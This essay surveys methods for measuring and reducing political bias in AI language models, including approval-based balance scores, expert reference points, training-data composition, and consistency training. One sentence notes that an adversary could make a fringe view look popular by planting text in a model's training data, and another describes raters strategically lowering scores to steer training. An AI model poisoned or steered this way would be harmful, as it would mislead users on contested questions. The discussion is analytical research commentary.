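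Across 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. Combining the best responses from all eight models would have raised this only to 0.69. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight did worse than a hypothetical response that always represented only the largest group. But these scores depend on small groups. Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 people. A viewpoint held by 5% of them is about three people, who determine a sixth of the unweighted score on the gun-control question.

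Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant ratings from Westwood's team, using the seven models and 15 questions the two studies share. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. A correlation of that size among seven models could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage on the political questions, yet ranked as the second most slanted model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral by leaving out some people's views, while an answer that includes several views can seem biased.

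The balanced responses in PARETO suggest that this trade-off can be avoided, at least when there are two sides. Stray and colleagues also point out that adding a viewpoint can lower another group's approval and make the response tiresome to read. The OvertonScore can't measure these effects directly, and in principle adding a viewpoint never lowers it.

### Choosing the people and the sides

PARETO's participants were Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The team aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Because the formula averages approval within each side, changing the relative size of the sides wouldn't alter the scores, which is an advantage over averaging everyone's slant ratings. But the scores still depend on the mix of views within each side. Suppose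 people who want abortion illegal in every case give a response 0.40, and people who would allow some exceptions give it 0.70. Their side's score is 0.55 if the two groups are equally large but 0.64 if the first group is only a fifth of the side, so the same response could look biased in one sample and balanced in the other.

The survey question used to sort people into sides also matters. Stray and colleagues used the same gun-control question as Poole-Dayan and colleagues, but sorted people into two sides rather than six viewpoints. On student debt, one version of their question mentions cancelling $10,000 per borrower and another mentions no limit. Someone who supports only the smaller sum could be placed on either side, depending on the wording.

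Still, there are good reasons to define sides issue by issue. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty did not fit the usual left-right line well. A single division into Democrats and Republicans would miss these disagreements.

For issues with more than two sides, the researchers suggest a method that finds $k$ representative positions among $n$ people. It guarantees representation to any group of at least $n/k$ people whose views are close enough together. Among 1,000 people, a group needs 250 members if there are four positions and 100 if there are ten. The method is fair to people once someone has chosen $k$, but the choice of $k$ determines which minorities are large enough to be guaranteed representation. Stray thinks the practical limit may be three to five groups. He notes that an adversary could make a fringe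 position look popular by planting text in a model's training data.

Developers also have to decide whether large and small sides should count equally. Suppose an issue splits people 70 to 30. Response P scores 0.80 with the larger side and 0.50 with the smaller, and response Q scores 0.68 with both. A developer who averaged everyone's ratings would choose P, by 0.71 to 0.68, whereas equal approval favours Q. In some cases, Stray and colleagues would allow approval to be proportional to each side's size. Taken literally, that rule would treat a response as balanced if it scored 0.70 with the larger side and 0.30 with the smaller, even though the smaller side dislikes it.

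Stray and colleagues prefer equality by default, partly because it gives small groups as much say as large ones. They give the same reason in reply to critics who argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves existing power. This is a good reply when the weaker group is a minority, but it doesn't help a weaker group that is at least as large as the stronger one, as women have often been. They add that people dispute who holds the power, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from the shared source of information.

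### When one side is mistaken

Any group can block a response by disliking it, even when the group is wrong. Limiting the standard to questions of value, as Stray and colleagues do, doesn't remove this problem, because those questions also involve facts. For example, a user might ask whether the law should require labels on GM food. One response states plainly that toxicologists consider the food safe, and scores 0.80 with opponents of labels and 0.40 with supporters. Another describes the evidence as "disputed", and scores 0.62 and 0.60. If these are the only two candidates, both are on the frontier, and the standard selects the less accurate one.

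People could also withhold approval on purpose. GPT's default averaged 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals, and the balanced response averaged 0.68 and 0.69. If liberals knew that their ratings would steer training, they could mark the default down to 0.60 and the balanced response down to 0.49. Both groups would then appear to approve of the default equally, and it would be chosen over the balanced response. The participants in PARETO had no such incentive, but a company that trained its models on these ratings would create one.

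The researchers' main reply is a hypothesis that equal approval will push models towards factual responses. Each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, so a misleading response should lose approval. They cite research in which a similar partisan process worked for crowdsourced fact-checking, but leave testing the hypothesis to future studies. In the GM example, opponents of labels would have to rate the misleading response below 0.20 for the accurate one to win. It might be easier to write a third response that states the evidence plainly and takes seriously other reasons for labels, such as a wish to know how farmers grow food. If both sides rated that response highly, the standard would reward both accuracy and tact.

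PARETO's results hint that a response can be more balanced yet have less factual support. Among comments on responses that participants liked, 24% of those on default responses praised factual accuracy and 10% praised evidence, compared with 13% and 3% of those on balanced responses. The balanced responses had to be short, and a language model classified the comments, so this is weak evidence against the hypothesis. A stronger test would insert a known factual error into some responses and check whether approval fell on both the side the error helped and the side it hurt.

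Stray and colleagues also defend including views that many people consider wrong or harmful. They argue that once enough people hold a view to create a real controversy, suppressing it is likely to do more harm than including it, because a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. Stray would usually leave the case for a flat earth out of an answer about the planet's shape, but he would include even that for a user who believes the earth is flat, hoping that the better arguments would prove more convincing. Two people could then get different answers to the same question, both neutral by this standard, because the sides depend on who is asking.

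## Expert judgment as the reference point

Most readers can say whether a response about rents or the climate seems slanted, but few can check whether it is true. Experts on the subject, such as climate scientists, can supply the right answer, so that a model counts as biased when it departs from what they believe. Experts in reporting disputes fairly can write rules for a neutral answer, which a model can follow even on questions that have no right answer.

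### Two gaps between experts and the public

In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 US adults, 48% said that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity, and 22% said mostly because of natural patterns (NCSE, *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats named human activity as the main cause, but only 21% of Republicans did. In *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues found that 98.7% of 153 climate experts attributed the warming mostly to human activity.

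Economists are to the right of the public on rent control. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the IGM Forum, polls a panel of prominent economists. In 2012 it asked whether limits on rent increases in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. PolicyEd reports that 95% disagreed and 1% agreed, while Fortune (2025) reports that 2% agreed. The panel was also sceptical of the Biden administration's proposal to cap rent increases by large landlords at 5%. According to the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*, 74% disagreed that the cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off and 2% agreed, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence. In the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, 32 of the 41 economists who answered disagreed that a four-year rent freeze would substantially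 improve the availability of affordable housing, six were uncertain and three agreed.

The public likes the idea much more. Redfin's *Roughly 4 in 5 U.S. Residents Believe There Should Be Caps* (2024) reports that 82% of 1,802 people surveyed wanted caps on rent increases, including 86% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

A model that sided with the experts on both questions could look almost unbiased if its gaps from public opinion were averaged. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), a model that always blames human activity for warming scores 0 and the public scores 0.52, a gap of −0.52. If the model always opposes rent caps, it scores 1 and the public scores 0.18, a gap of +0.82. The average is +0.15, a modest lean to the right. GBH (2026) reports a Massachusetts poll in which 56% supported a 5% cap, and using that figure instead lowers the average to +0.02. The model would still disagree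 with about half the public on each question.

The gap between experts and the public is less certain on rent than on climate, because the public said whether there should be rent caps, while the economists predicted their effects. If a model opposes caps because of the economists' forecast, its position also depends on a value judgment that the forecast doesn't contain.

### False balance

A developer could avoid taking sides by giving each side equal space. When the evidence strongly favours one side, this is called false balance. Of the 153 climate experts, 151 (98.7%) were on one side, but an answer that quotes one scientist from each side suggests an even split.

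The psychologist Derek Koehler tested how quoting experts from both sides affects readers in experiments published in 2016. Everyone saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought there was less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling settled issues from contested ones, even though they had the full count in front of them. The results suggest that a chatbot that correctly reports "98.7% of experts" and then gives each side a paragraph could still leave users thinking that the question is open.

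Many Americans underestimate the agreement among climate scientists. NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 58% know that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 20% believe there is a lot of disagreement and 19% say they don't know enough. A survey like this can't show how much of the confusion comes from balanced coverage.

### Does training for truth move a model to the left?

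If one party's claims fit the evidence better, training a model to be truthful could also shift it politically toward that party. This would create a problem for rules such as the US government's, under which models should be both truth-seeking and neutral.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models, the programs that score responses in RLHF. They trained models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts that covered science, claims from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw out false answers, and simple facts written by language models. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size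 and collection. Larger models usually leaned further left, and Exler and colleagues later found the same pattern with German party positions.

The models are now obsolete, but the result is still hard to explain. Fulay and colleagues first looked for political content in the facts. They found very little (about 2% in one collection and under 1% in the others), and the lean appeared even though they had removed that content before training. They then considered whether style could explain it. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give both lower scores. They tested this with a much simpler model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts but no clear match on the other three collections, so style probably explains only a small part of the result.

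The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the left-leaning statements were simply truer. When each topic's adjustment is added to the overall lean, the truth-trained models preferred left-leaning statements by 0.23 points on labour unions but by only 0.07 on climate change, where experts most clearly support one side's factual claims. They preferred right-leaning statements by 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes. Also, many of the statements are opinions, which a collection of science facts can't show to be true or false.

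Other explanations are possible. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like facts. The models may also have learned from pretraining text that factual and left-leaning writing tend to appear together. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that any aligned model will lean left. Even if that is right about the overall lean, it doesn't explain the exceptions for taxes and the death penalty.

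A better test would separate a model's opinions from its factual mistakes. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) does this by checking models' answers about whether one thing raises or lowers another against published economic research. If a model's mistakes favour one side more often than the other, a commitment to truth can't explain the imbalance.

### Ordinary people or lawyers

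Courts often ask what a reasonable person would think, and lawyers and the public can give different answers. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) compared AI models' answers with those of both groups. In one scenario, a business tells a customer that there is no fee, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 for each payment. An earlier study had asked ordinary people and legal professionals to rate how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel put the same questions to eight models and measured whether each model's ratings were closer to the public's average or the legal professionals' average.

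Five models were closer to the public. The other three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the lawyers, so a tester would find less bias in them with lawyers as the reference point than with the public. The nearest group also depended on the question. On average, the models matched the public on whether a court would enforce the fee but rated the fee as less fair than the public did.

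This clearly shows that the reference group matters, but it is weak evidence that models in general answer like the public. The result could be due to chance, since eight coin tosses would produce at least five heads 36% of the time. Arbel had also told the models to play members of a nationally representative group, which moved them towards the public's answers. The article describes the professionals both as people from Harvard and Yale law schools and as clerks in California courts, so it isn't clear which lawyers the models were closer to.

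Arbel's test on negligence instead compares the public with legal doctrine. Legal textbooks teach that carelessness depends mainly on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Ordinary people in an earlier study cared more about custom. They rated someone who skipped a precaution about 5 points more negligent, on a 21-point scale, if 90% of people took it than if 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worthwhile made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The models' ratings differed by 9.7 points for custom and 4.4 points for cost. They gave custom too much weight by the textbooks' standard, but judged against the public, they had the order right and exaggerated both effects.

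### Experts as authors of the rules

Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses experts in the second way. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, it interviewed senior practitioners, including journalists and people from intelligence and foreign policy. They concluded that neutrality depends on the request as well as the response, so the rules differ by type of request. The table applies the published principles to rent control.

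| Type of request | Example | What a neutral response does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Do rent caps reduce the supply of housing? | Gives the evidence without treating weak claims as equal to strong ones |
| Directed | Write a speech supporting a rent freeze. | Writes the speech, with no penalty for taking one side |
| Loaded | Why do economists hate tenants? | Corrects the premise without swinging to the other side |
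| Normative | Should my city cap rents? | Presents the positions in balance and doesn't steer the user |
| Open-ended | How should I think about rent control? | Explains real complexity and doesn't use "nuance" to cover a one-sided answer |

These rules handle false balance better than requiring equal space for each view would, because they require balance on normative questions and accuracy on factual ones. A model still has to work out which kind of question it has received, and "Is rent control a good idea?" could be either.

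In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain how Forum AI automated the process. Other experts applied the rules to about 300 pairs of requests and responses, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then revised an AI judge's instructions, without changing the rules, until its verdicts matched the experts' as closely as possible. On about 160 new pairs, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' final verdicts, on a different scale whose maximum is also 1.

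Experts agreed much less on whether factual claims were true than on neutrality, with a score of only 0.39. This seems surprising because facts should be easier to settle, but Wilde and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and experts could reasonably differ on how many states had to do so for the claim to count as true. High agreement on neutrality therefore shows that the rules are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way, but not that they are the right rules.

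Forum AI accepts this limit and makes "no claim that these are the only or best definitions of neutrality". It has published the main principles but keeps the full flowcharts private, so outsiders can't check exactly what it counts as neutral.

Wilde and colleagues used the judges to grade four models' answers to 3,135 requests in May 2026.

| Model | Neutral responses | Responses with no false claims | Direction of non-neutral responses |
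|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each left |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model by a wide margin but only third on neutrality, so a developer can't assume that improving one will improve the other. The accuracy figures depend partly on length, because a single false claim was enough to fail a response, and Claude made about 17 checkable claims per response while GPT-5.5 made about 14. The last column covers only responses that failed the neutrality test and had a clear direction. Claude's failures leaned more to one side than Gemini's, but the two models failed at nearly the same low rate. A Claude model judged neutrality and a GPT model judged political direction, so two of the four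 companies whose models were tested also supplied a judge.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* also reports that AI judges without expert guidance did much worse at rating the quality of sources. The researchers scored every judge by its agreement with experts, so this result shows that models don't arrive at the experts' standard by themselves. It doesn't show that the models' own standard is worse, because a judge with a different and equally good standard would also have scored badly.

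### Experts who change their minds

A reference point is less useful if the people who set it would give a different answer a few months later. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore some business proposals after about three months in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although none moved by more than one point. They don't report the number of scores, which could be as few as eight, so the exact percentage means little.

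Their other results matter more for Forum AI's method. They tried to make a small language model imitate each of nine experts. For seven of the nine, the model predicted the expert's scores less accurately when told how the expert claimed to decide than when given only the expert's background. The experts had written down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Imitation was also much harder for judgments that need outside knowledge or values. On average, the model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness.

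Forum AI has some protection against this problem because it checks whether other experts can apply its written rules consistently. But business proposals and political responses are different tasks, and agreement between two experts this month doesn't guarantee that next year's experts will agree with them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* leaves open whether an equally qualified panel would have set a different standard. Forum AI could find out by having a second panel write its own rules from scratch and counting how many verdicts change.

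### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that experts have political views too. American academics are much more often Democrats than Republicans, so a model that follows them might adopt their party's views. Rent control is a good counterexample, because economists reject a policy that Democratic politicians have proposed and most Democratic voters like. PolicyEd also notes that the Clark Center's panel covers a range of ideologies. But one example doesn't show that politics never affects research. Politics could also affect which questions researchers study, even if their answers are honest.

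Forum AI tries to balance the experts who write rules by recruiting panels with different viewpoints and a bipartisan advisory board. This protects against favouring one party, but is weaker protection against views that senior people in both parties share. People who distrust institutions may also find nobody like themselves among former intelligence directors and bank executives.

Another objection is that choosing the experts is already a value choice. In 2009, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, 80% of Earth scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, compared with 97.4% of actively publishing climate scientists. A tester could therefore move the reference point by about 17 percentage points by choosing a different group. The best reply is to try several reasonable definitions of an expert and check whether the answer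 changes. Myers and colleagues did this in their later survey, in which about a quarter of the invited scientists took part. Agreement ranged from 91% to 100% and generally rose with expertise. The conclusion is the same for any of those groups, so the choice of experts hardly matters on this question.

The choice of experts matters more when different professions study different consequences. An economist can estimate how a rent freeze affects the supply of housing, while a doctor might study how eviction affects health. Choosing one of them as the expert on rent control requires a judgment about which consequences count.

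Someone could correctly object that facts don't settle values. Robert Shimer, one of the economists who strongly disagreed that New York's rent freeze would improve availability, wrote that it would make housing more affordable for people already in the apartments and less affordable for people who aren't. Someone who thinks that protecting current tenants matters most could accept this forecast and still support the freeze. A model that followed the economists would report both effects and let the user decide which matters more.

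### Where experts are most reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and its experts get enough practice with feedback. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites their work in support of using experts, but some fields meet these conditions better than others. A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right. Economists can compare housing in cities with and without rent caps, though the cities differ in many other ways. Political forecasters have to wait years to learn whether their long-range predictions were right, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that those predictions were poor.

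Expert consensus is the best reference point for factual questions on which the evidence is extensive and different groups of specialists agree, such as the cause of global warming or the safety of GM food. For the likely effects of a new policy, expert judgment is still a better reference point than public opinion, but a model should report how uncertain the experts are. The Clark Center lets its panelists answer "uncertain", and many do on harder questions.

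No later event shows whether a response was neutral, so experts can write rules for neutrality for decades without learning whether their standard is any good. The nearest thing to feedback would come from users on both sides. Forum AI could show them responses that its judge passed and responses that its judge failed, and check whether the passed responses get higher and more equal approval.

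## Balanced text and training experiments

Experts judge responses that a model has already written. A developer could act earlier by choosing training text in which opposing views appear in fixed proportions. For GM food, a balanced corpus put the reference point at 50% because it had equal text on each side. But a corpus that is balanced by one measure can be unbalanced by another.

### Four ways to balance a collection

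Suppose a developer collects articles about whether to introduce a carbon tax. Supporters mostly wrote short opinion pieces, while opponents wrote long reports that often repeat each other. A poll finds that 60% of the public support the tax.

| What the developer counts | For the tax | Against the tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 100 | 100 | Balanced |
| Words | 60,000 | 180,000 | 3 to 1 against |
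| Different arguments | 12 | 4 | 3 to 1 in favour |
| Articles needed to match the public | 120 | 80 | Too few in favour |

The word count matters most for pretraining, because the model makes a prediction for every token. With 100 articles on each side, opponents supply three quarters of the text that the model learns to predict. The developer could equalise the word counts by keeping only a third of the opponents' articles, but the collection would then have three times as many articles in favour as against.

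Counting arguments comes closer to what a reader would call balance, but someone has to decide when two arguments are the same. Equalising their quality is harder still, because if one side has better evidence, the developer can do it only by leaving out that side's best work, which produces false balance.

A collection can also be balanced overall but one-sided on every issue. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that left-leaning and right-leaning documents often covered the same issues, but only the left-leaning ones focused on renewable energy and affordable housing, and only the right-leaning ones on gun laws and Christianity. If a model were trained on a hundred left-wing articles about renewable energy and a hundred right-wing articles about guns, its training data would be evenly split overall but include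 only one side of each debate.

### Where the labels "left" and "right" come from

All of these counts require someone to label the text first, and the labels have their own reference point. One option is to label each text by its author's party. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the parties. Given one text from each party, this direction ranks them correctly 94.5% of the time. "Left" in this direction means "like what Democrats in Congress tweet", so if both parties moved to the right, the same text would appear further left.

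Ceron and colleagues had two language models classify documents instead. The instructions list "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning terms, and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning ones. But "estate tax" is the tax's name in American law, so an accountant's guide to inheritance would contain a term from the left-leaning list. That term alone needn't determine the guide's label, because the instructions also cover policy positions and omissions.

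Ratings of news outlets are a third source of labels. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to place about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left (−3) to far right (+3), based on each article's headline and first paragraph. They took the correct labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines ratings by organisations such as AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The models often called neutral articles left-leaning, and their ratings were on average 0.26 points too far left. They correctly identified 48% of centre articles, 19% of far-left ones and 2% of far-right ones.

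The labels probably explain some of these errors. Each article takes its outlet's label, so a plain report of a court ruling counts as far-right if a far-right outlet published it, and a model that calls it neutral is marked wrong. That can't explain why the models did so much worse on the far right than on the far left, unless far-right outlets publish more plain reports. If the −0.26 covers all the articles, it partly reflects right-wing articles that the models placed too close to the centre.

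Nearly all these models scored as libertarian left on the Political Compass. They labeled neutral news as leaning left, whereas a left-wing person affected by the hostile media effect would see it as leaning right. Sakhawat and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's economic position and its errors on economic news. A developer therefore can't choose a neutral classifier by picking a model that gives centrist answers to a questionnaire.

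### What training collections contain

Ceron and colleagues sampled six openly available collections of training text. Four were for pretraining and two for later stages, in which a model learns from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino3 | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
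| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | Pairs of answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection, though most documents are neither. The exact ratios are less certain. When Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If it missed documents at the same rates in Dolma3, the true left-to-right ratio there would be about 2.3 rather than 1.8. But it also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Since most web pages are neutral, even a much smaller error rate could account for many of the documents counted as left- or right-leaning in the table.

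As a check, the researchers classified news articles by outlet. In RefinedWeb, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Both methods show a left-wing majority, but a developer balancing RefinedWeb by deletion would remove 56% of left-leaning documents using the classifier's count, compared with 84% of articles from left-leaning outlets using the outlet count.

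Ceron and colleagues also compared the collections with the models trained on them. They measured the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, using 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. The average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training documents was 0.88. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) made a similar comparison using US Supreme Court cases and, according to Ceron and colleagues, also found a strong correlation with the training data.

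These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The four pretraining collections correlate with each other at 0.96 on the same eight issues, so a model would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level, so a model could be further left than its training text by the same amount on every issue and still correlate with it perfectly. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results don't show that changing the text would change the model.

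They also argue against giving every opinion an equal chance, because this could mean including apologies for Nazism. They would rather developers documented what their collections contain. That is sensible, because documentation lets people calculate how far a collection is from their own reference point, although the developer still has to choose what to include.

### Experiments with partisan text

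To find out whether text causes a lean, researchers have to train models on different text and compare them. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued each model's pretraining on one of six similarly sized collections of left, centre or right text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass test. RoBERTa, for example, filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "oppose".

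Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left, and right-wing text moved them to the right. The largest change the paper highlights came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and news text moved it by 0.64, though the collections were about the same size. Developers therefore can't assume that equal amounts of text will influence a model equally.

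The experiment also had two definitions of "centre". For news, it meant outlets that AllSides rated as centrist, but for Reddit, it meant forums that weren't about politics. The centrist news text contains political arguments with a moderate slant, while the Reddit text contains hardly any political arguments. Each model received text from only one category, so the results don't show what an even mixture would do.

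A balanced collection may not stay balanced once models add to it. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on social media posts, had it write new ones, and added those to the pool along with more human posts. They trained a fresh model on a sample from the pool and repeated the cycle for 20 generations. The political lean grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the lean of the human posts. The same process is likely to happen on the web as models write more of it, so developers would have to measure balance again for each new collection.

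Later training can also hide what a model learned from its pretraining text. *The Neutral Mask* compares a pretrained model with a version later trained to follow instructions. When the researchers pushed each model's internal activity in a partisan direction, the pretrained model wrote partisan text, but the instruction-trained model still wrote balanced text. The partisan score shifted by the same amount in both, but this follows from how the researchers calculate the score, so the real finding is the difference in the text. Users see only the text, but a developer who retrains the model may need to know that the partisan structure is still there.

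Some researchers have tried using partisan text to teach even-handedness. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from 3,240 pairs of political requests. Each training response takes one of four perspectives: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. The model sees a label for the perspective during training, and the researchers later ask for an "UNBIASED" response. They hypothesize that this will produce more even-handed answers than training without labels or with shuffled ones. Even if it works, the model's "unbiased" answers could still depend on the four perspectives. For example, if the moderately conservative responses were almost as strong as the strongly conservative ones, the middle of the range might be further right.

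### Training a model towards a midpoint

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, from the Center for AI Safety, puts the midpoint into the training reward. The paper addresses covert bias, where a model states no opinion but treats comparable topics differently. In its example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of objections when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter, more careful critique.

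The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model kept about 500 that had a clear left–right dimension, and the researchers turned each into a request such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For every topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample responses, called anchors. The researchers instructed it to write one as a secret left-wing activist and the other as a secret right-wing activist, while seeming neutral and making no false claims in either.

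The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with Gemini as the judge. The judge used the anchors to score each response from 1 (left) to 5 (right). It also scored helpfulness from 0 to 2, because a model could otherwise reach the midpoint by writing nothing of substance. The reward multiplies the points for balance by the points for helpfulness:

| Response | Strong slant (1 or 5) | Slight slant (2 or 4) | Balanced (3) |
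|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Sits on the fence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A helpful response with a slight slant earns 6, more than a balanced but noncommittal one. This ranking reflects a deliberate choice about how much slant to accept to avoid an empty answer, and different scores could reverse it. Another 500 training requests asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and on these the model was rewarded only for being helpful.

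To test the result, the researchers used 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked in several ways for the case for and against each topic, which produced 1,000 pairs of responses. GPT-5.5 scored each pair for "sentiment consistency" (similar tone and framing) and each response for helpfulness.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
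|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Helpfulness consistency is an average over all the responses, so it doesn't show whether a model treats both sides equally. A model that helps one side fully and the other half as well scores 75%, the same as a model that helps both sides at 75%. The sentiment score is better evidence of even-handedness. The trained model came first under all four judges the researchers tried, although its sentiment score varied from 45% to 62% depending on the judge.

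The trained Qwen model also had an advantage over the other models because its training used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques as the test, and many of its training requests resembled the test's. Results on a separate set of paired requests, written by other researchers, are therefore more convincing. On that set, the training raised Qwen's even-handedness from 82% to 98%, ahead of the five leading models tested. Simply instructing Claude Opus 4.7 to be even-handed raised its sentiment consistency on the main test by 11.5 points but lowered its helpfulness by 11.9 points.

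Treating paired topics alike is the right aim only if they deserve similar treatment. One of the 50 pairs is drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs. If research has found more harm from one than from the other, an accurate model asked for evidence that each is bad should write a stronger case against the more harmful one, and the judge could count that difference as bias.

The training also changed which policies the model preferred. On an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0. The researchers used another language model to simulate the politicians' preferences, so the axis is approximate. They point out that the midpoint of an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate before making recommendations.

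### How moving an anchor moves the target

Suppose we could measure slant on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). If the left anchor is at $L$ and the right anchor at $R$, the target is $(L+R)/2$, so moving one anchor moves the target by half as much. With anchors at −6 and +6, the target is 0. If Gemini writes a milder right-wing anchor, at +2, the target becomes −2.

| Response's slant | Judge's score with anchors at −6 and +6 | Reward if helpful | Judge's score with anchors at −6 and +2 | Reward if helpful |
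|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| −2 | 2 (rounded) | 6 | 3 | 12 |

The two responses have swapped places, although neither has changed. A real judge reads the anchors as examples rather than calculating a midpoint, so the shift might be smaller or less regular. But the researchers acknowledge that a model trained with lopsided anchors would inherit them as its definition of "balanced".

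The researchers checked four models as possible writers of anchors. Gemini's two anchors differed enough to be usable for 97.6% of topics, compared with only 44.6% for GPT-5.5, which sometimes refused the right-wing role or wrote a right-wing anchor that leaned left. This audit would catch a model that won't write from one of the two sides, but it would miss the problem in the table, because anchors at −6 and +2 are easy to tell apart. The researchers could check for that problem by asking equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers how strongly each anchor leans.

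### One encyclopedia as the yardstick for another

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, and presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. To test that claim, researchers have to decide what an unbiased encyclopedia would look like.

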